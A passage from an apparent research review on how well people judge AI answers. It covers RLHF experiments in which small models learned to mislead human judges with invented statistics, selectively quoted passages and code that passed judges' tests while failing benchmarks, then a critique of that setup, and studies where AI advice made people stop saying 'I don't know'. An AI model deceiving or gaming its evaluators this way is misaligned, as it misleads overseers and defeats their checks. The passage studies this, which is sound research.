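Even if people had judged all 280 correctly, total accuracy would have been 93.5%, because no person saw the roughly 125 errors that the AI made with high confidence. These were more than half of all its errors. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result, so it may work less well on new ones. Some of the gain from quotations may reflect practice, because the people who saw them could have taken part in earlier rounds. In the later round, the combination reached 90.3% when practised raters judged unaided and 90.5%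 when they saw quotations.

Shi and colleagues calculated the score someone would get by always picking the better of Sonnet's answer and a person's. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items, and people working alone were right on another 12.7%, so the maximum score was 78.0%. If people had seen the candidate answers first, the maximum would drop to about 72%, because they would correct fewer of Sonnet's errors.

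The 78.0% includes lucky guesses, so it is not a realistic target. About half of the items had only two possible answers. If all of them did, someone who always chose correctly between Sonnet's answer and a coin toss would score 83%. Lucky guesses also affect the finding that people make a better partner for Sonnet than Gemini does. On the test items, the maximum was 79.1% for Sonnet with people and 74.9% for Sonnet with Gemini. People's errors overlap less with Sonnet's than Gemini's do, but random errors would overlap less too.

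Some of the human corrections were clearly not due to chance. On one group of household-robot tasks, people refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet would have carried out, while Sonnet refused only two that people would have allowed. But people also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only one that people accepted, so part of people's advantage came from being more cautious.

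To use such corrections, a system needs a sign that the person is right and the model is wrong. Confidence was too weak a sign. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The figure was 68% for Gemini and 64% for agreement among the human raters. Adjusting the confidence scores to match average accuracy does not solve this, because even well-calibrated scores may not help identify which answers to replace.

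Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and forms of help. Even when they picked the rule that had done best on the test items, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone. One of the more successful methods, which chose whichever side gave more consistent answers, scored 67.9% on the test items, against 67.0% for Sonnet and a maximum of 79.1%. On 39 of the unsafe robot tasks that people had judged correctly, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, so the method chose Sonnet's answer. Another rule, paired with Gemini, always chose the AI.

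*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* found a similarly small gain, from 68.9% to 69.3%. Its confidence scores separated right from wrong answers about deception no better than chance. The researchers noticed that people were better at recognising social manipulation and the AI was better at recognising technical threats. Shi and colleagues used such patterns to assign questions by topic, but on average this did no better than using the AI alone.

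Even a good rule for choosing between a person's judgement and a model's depends on the person having judged independently. In one item, a trading program bought shares after receiving inside information and reported the tips to its manager. Sonnet judged the report deceptive, but the reference answer was that it was not deceptive, because it disclosed the tips. Sonnet's confidence was low enough that the decision would go to people under a rule based on confidence. All three people who worked alone gave the right answer, while all three who had seen Sonnet's candidate answers gave the wrong one, though with less confidence.

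## What makes wrong answers convincing

In most of the debate and consultancy experiments, researchers told an adviser to defend a wrong answer. A model may also become good at defending wrong answers without being told to, if its training rewards whatever people approve. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge the answers of small language models before and after RLHF. People approved more answers after the training, although the models were right about as often as before.

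### Training on human approval

Thirty-five readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged answers to questions about texts from QuALITY. They had three minutes to consider two possible answers and a model's argument for one of them, and they could search the text during that time. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers had dropped weak judges after a trial round, including readers who agreed with every argument. Judges did not know whether the model had produced an answer before or after the training.

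Training takes thousands of verdicts, so the researchers used automatic scores in place of human approval. For the reading questions, they tried one score that imitated people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY texts and another that imitated the general preferences of people who compare chatbots on the website Chatbot Arena. For programs, they used a simple substitute for the few easy tests that human judges tend to write.

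| | Reading, general preferences | Reading, verdicts on arguments | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The first two rows are enough to work out which answers gained from the training. Each extra approval of a wrong answer adds an error, and each extra approval of a right answer removes one. If the share of right answers stays the same, then:

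extra wrong answers approved = (rise in approval + rise in errors) / 2

extra right answers approved = (rise in approval − rise in errors) / 2

The training made wrong answers more convincing without making right ones much more so. When it used general preferences, readers approved about eight more wrong answers and one more right answer per 100. When it used verdicts on arguments, they approved 11 more wrong answers and five fewer right ones. For programs, all 14 extra approvals were for wrong ones.

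The 58.5% error rate in Wen and colleagues' experiment is worse than tossing a coin. Parrish and colleagues' online workers, who had 90 seconds with a story and no arguments, were right 63–70% of the time. The two experiments used different questions, and Wen and colleagues counted an unsure reader as rejecting the answer, but the gap in accuracy suggests that a hurried reader can judge less accurately with a convincing argument than with none.

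Between 71% and 90% of the judges, depending on the setup, made more errors after the training, so a few gullible judges cannot explain these results. Reduced effort doesn't explain them either, because readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and tested them slightly more.

### What misled the judges

The models invented evidence both before and after training, but it was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant before training and more convincing afterwards. In one answer about open-access journals, the model supported the wrong option with economic statistics that Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated. A reader agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as the reason. The trained models also selected genuine passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, which is harder to catch because a reader who checks will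 find the passage.

Training on approval also made the arguments more consistent. Before training, one answer explained in detail why one option was right and then argued for the other, and the reader noticed. Self-contradiction was also the most common reason that participants in Si and colleagues' study gave for rejecting a wrong explanation. The training therefore seems to have removed one of the few signs of error that people can detect without knowing the subject. In other arguments, a faulty causal step that had been obvious before training became subtle.

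The students judging programs relied heavily on tests. The untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a student wrote, but after training, some wrong programs passed every test the student tried, usually three to five. One of these passed only 27% of the benchmark's own tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% but often failed a student's first test. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate, named parts, so students who could not follow the code depended even more on their tests.

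Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. These models were right more often, and their wrong answers misled people far less. On reading questions, people were misled less partly because this training did not improve the models' arguments, so readers were often unsure, and unsure replies counted as rejections.

### Whether ordinary training has this effect

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, argues that an unrealistic setup may have caused much of the experiment's result. During training on the reading questions, the model saw only the first 482 tokens of each text, about a tenth of the average length. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the shortened texts with the full ones, it judged that 86–89% of the shortened texts contained too little information to settle the question. The model that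 scored the answers saw none of the text. The model being trained could therefore seldom work out the right answer, and the score could not reward it for doing so.

The effect of this is easiest to see from what determines approval. If p is the share of answers that are right, h the share of right answers that judges accept, and f the false acceptance rate, then:

approval = p × h + (1 − p) × f

Before training with the general preferences, readers accepted 47% of wrong answers and, if half of the answers were right, roughly 65% of right ones. If a model then gave 10 more right answers per 100, approval would rise by only 1.8 points, because readers would already have accepted nearly half of the wrong answers they replaced. If readers became 10 points more likely to accept every answer, right or wrong, approval would rise by 10 points. A judge who knows nothing about the text accepts right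 and wrong answers about equally often, so a model gains no approval by being right. But with a judge who accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, 10 more right answers per 100 would raise approval by 8.5 points.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training on general preferences with a newer model (Llama 3.1 8B), full texts and instructions to reason before answering. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the texts again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. In the original setup, the score had risen while accuracy fell. This no longer happened, so that pattern depended on the older model or its instructions as well as on the missing text.

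No one judged the retrained model's answers, so its remaining errors may be as convincing as those in the original experiment. Suppose readers accepted 47% of the model's wrong answers before retraining and 70% after. They would still accept fewer wrong answers, about 20 per 100 answers instead of 24, because the model makes fewer errors. But they would reject only eight wrong answers instead of 27, so checking would improve much less on the model's own accuracy.

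In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues say they intended the score to be flawed because they wanted it to represent people who have too little time to check a long text. They add that popular training software often shortens texts, and that they never explicitly rewarded deception. The critics object that the paper did not mention these features, and that judges in earlier hidden-text experiments had help such as verified quotations. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, points out that the paper had presented its training as standard and that later papers cited it as a natural example.

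The critics accept that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. They also accept the human results, in which people approved many more wrong answers from the trained models. They question how often ordinary training would produce such models. Their doubt is weaker for the programming problems. About a third of those problem descriptions were cut short, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect.

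Both of the original models dated from 2023 and had about seven billion parameters. A current model can process a whole text and answer many more such questions correctly, which makes correct answers an easier route to approval than misleading ones. On questions it cannot answer, there is still an incentive to sound right. Its arguments would also be better even without further training, which could make its errors harder to catch.

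The time limits also matter, since a judge reading 250 words a minute can get through only about a fifth of a typical QuALITY text in three minutes. Wen and colleagues did not vary the limit, so their study doesn't show how much more time would have helped. They point out that people who rate chatbots online may spend only about a minute on each comparison. More time should help more when judges can look up the evidence and understand it, as with a story, than when they lack the training to follow the answer.

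### Fluency, length, detail and stated confidence

Judges who cannot check what an answer says may go by how it is written. Suppose a fluent style makes people accept a larger share of answers, by the same amount d for right and wrong ones. If p is again the share of answers that are right, then:

change in accuracy = (2p − 1) × d

A persuasive style can seem to improve people's judgement while leading them to accept more wrong answers. If a style raises acceptance of right and wrong answers alike by 10 percentage points, and 80% of the answers are right, people accept eight more right answers and two more wrong ones per 100, so their accuracy rises by six points. When half of the answers are right, their accuracy doesn't change. A feature helps people tell right from wrong only if it raises acceptance of right answers more than acceptance of wrong ones.

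Fluency probably doesn't make wrong answers convincing. In an experiment described in Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, people rated an eloquent system that gave false information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. The university's explanation is that the fluent language made up for the errors, but the result alone could also mean that people noticed neither. Either way, the ratings would not have helped anyone choose the more accurate system.

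A conversational manner seems to have a similar effect. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong. The conversation weakened people's usual assumption that machines lack human intuition. Tools for verifying the information made people more sceptical. But scepticism makes people's judgements more accurate only if they are sceptical mainly of wrong information, and trust ratings alone cannot show whether they were.

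The evidence on length is less consistent. Judges in Parrish and colleagues' study tended to favour longer arguments, which were no more likely to be right. However, the researchers did not vary length separately from content, so the longer arguments may have persuaded people because they contained more evidence. In the study of legal advice, people favoured the language model's advice even though it was shorter than the lawyers'.

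Detail can make a wrong answer more convincing or easier to detect. A precise figure makes an answer look well researched, as the statistics about open-access journals did, but it also gives the judge something to look up. Bowman and colleagues' participants could expose an invented quotation by searching the story for it. The quotation would only have reassured someone who lacked the text or the time to search it. Detail therefore helps judges tell right from wrong to the extent that they can check it and the answer depends on it.

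Stated confidence also raises trust, according to the Aalborg University master's thesis *Do you trust the chatbot*, although it made some people more sceptical. The thesis had only 24 participants, so it is weak evidence. Whether confidence should raise trust depends on how well it predicts a correct answer. Suppose a chatbot is right 75% of the time and sounds certain in 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. When it sounds certain, it is right 82% of the time, only slightly above the original 75%. When it sounds unsure, it is right 43% of the time, so its doubt tells a user much more than its certainty does.

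General warnings do not help people identify which answers are wrong, because they apply equally to right and wrong answers. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues tested a disclaimer about a chatbot's uncertain training data on 508 people who saw the chatbot's information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information.

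### When people stop saying "I don't know"

A judge who is unsure can decline to answer, and someone better informed can then take over. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to AI advice makes people less willing to decline. In five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. They could leave any question blank or say they did not know.

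The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always answered wrongly. The experiments therefore measure how people respond to bad advice and are not evidence that AI advice usually lowers accuracy.

In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the questions when they had no AI and 3% when they could consult it. In the three experiments that measured accuracy, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining. The others had no money at stake.

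| How people got advice | Paid for accuracy | Declined: no AI → AI | Right: no AI → AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| On request, payment explained once | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| On request, payment shown with every question | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| Shown automatically | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

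Without payment, average accuracy fell from 27.5% to 9.2% when AI advice was available. Only the experiment in the first two rows measured confidence. In that experiment, AI raised people's average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100 when they had nothing at stake, and from 38 to 74 when they had something at stake.

The third row of the table shows where the extra mistakes came from. Per 100 questions, people without AI gave 40 wrong answers and people with AI gave 87. Of these 47 extra wrong answers, 30 correspond to the fall in "I don't know" replies and 17 to the fall in right answers. Some people evidently accepted the AI's wrong suggestion on questions they would have got right without it.

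Participants had no way of knowing that the AI was unreliable on these questions. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because its advice was usually wrong. But three more capable models they tried were frequently right on every question except the hardest, which all three failed, so someone used to such models could reasonably have expected good advice. When nothing was at stake, participants also lost no more by answering wrongly than by saying "I don't know", so even a small chance that the AI was right was reason enough to answer.

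The researchers have not tested whether people stop declining to answer to the same extent when the AI is usually right. If they do, most of their additional answers would be right. For example, if people answered 41 more questions out of 100 by following an AI that is right on 90% of them, they would get about 37 of the 41 right and four wrong. But nobody would refer those four to an expert, because the people answering would no longer have said they were unsure.

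### What payment changed

Under the payment rule in these experiments, answering was worthwhile only for someone more than 50% sure. Many people with AI advice answered anyway. In the experiment that displayed the rule with every question, they were right 16% of the time and wrong 76% of the time, and lost an average of about 36 cents over six questions. People without AI lost about three cents, and anyone who always declined would have lost nothing. The basic fee for taking part was 30 pence.

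Payment did reduce the harm to accuracy. In that experiment, access to AI lowered the share of right answers by 17 points without payment and by 11 points with it. When the advice appeared automatically, payment reduced the loss from 20 points to 13. Both reductions were about a third. When the researchers explained the payment only once, the loss fell from 18 points to 16, which could easily be due to chance.

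The rate of "I don't know" answers recovered much less. In the second and third of these experiments, payment made people with AI decline to answer somewhat more often, but it did the same for people without AI. The difference between the two groups remained above 30 points. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI advice would weaken the effect of payment on declining, but found no sign of this in any of the three experiments.

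When the payment rule appeared with every question, people who had money at stake requested advice an average of 4.5 times out of six, compared with 5.3 for people who did not. Payment also doubled accuracy when the advice appeared automatically, so people with money at stake also rejected more of the advice they saw.

Payment had no such effect on the people who used Google DeepMind's fact-checker or on those in Recchia and colleagues' chat experiment. One likely reason for the difference is that people could answer about a quarter of the film questions on their own, so payment gave them a reason to use what they already knew. Non-expert judges have less knowledge to use, and paying them doesn't give them more. The stakes were also only 10 cents per question, and larger stakes might have more effect.

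### Persuasion, parity and training

People can find a wrong answer persuasive without finding it as persuasive as a right one. And even if the two are equally persuasive, it does not follow that training favours wrong answers. The experiments support these claims to different degrees:

| Study | Wrong answers persuaded people | They did so as well as right ones | Training favoured them |
|---|---|---|---|
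| Wen and colleagues | Yes | Yes, on reading questions after training | Yes, in a disputed setup |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
| Radboud University | Yes, judging by ratings | Only when the wrong answers were more fluent | Not tested |

The entry for Wen and colleagues' reading questions is calculated from their error rates. If about half of the answers were right, readers accepted right answers from the model trained on general preferences only about four percentage points more often than wrong ones. With the model trained on verdicts about arguments, they accepted wrong answers about 17 points more often than right ones.

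*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. On average, the model raised belief substantially when it argued for the theory and lowered it when it argued against, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants also rated the model as more informative when it promoted the conspiracy.

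The truth did have some advantages. Arguments against the conspiracy theories produced more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections reversed the effect of the arguments for them. When Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate information, it became much less effective at promoting conspiracies, so much of its persuasiveness must have come from false claims. A judge who could check those claims would have been harder to mislead.

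In other experiments, right answers were clearly more convincing. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, dishonest consultants convinced judges 40% of the time, less than half as often as honest consultants did. Denecke and Gabarron's participants accepted right medical advice far more often than wrong advice. Whether wrong answers persuade as well as right ones therefore depends on how skilfully someone defends them and on what the judge can check.

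Only Wen and colleagues used human judges to test whether training favours convincing wrong answers. With model judges, persuasiveness raised accuracy in Khan and colleagues' debates but lowered it in their consultancies. The later self-play study did not find this harm. These results are compatible because the reward for being right depends on the judge. By the formula for approval, a model gains h − f in approval for each wrong answer it replaces with a right one. This gain is smallest, and the incentive to be convincing instead is strongest, on questions where judges are worst at telling right answers from wrong ones.
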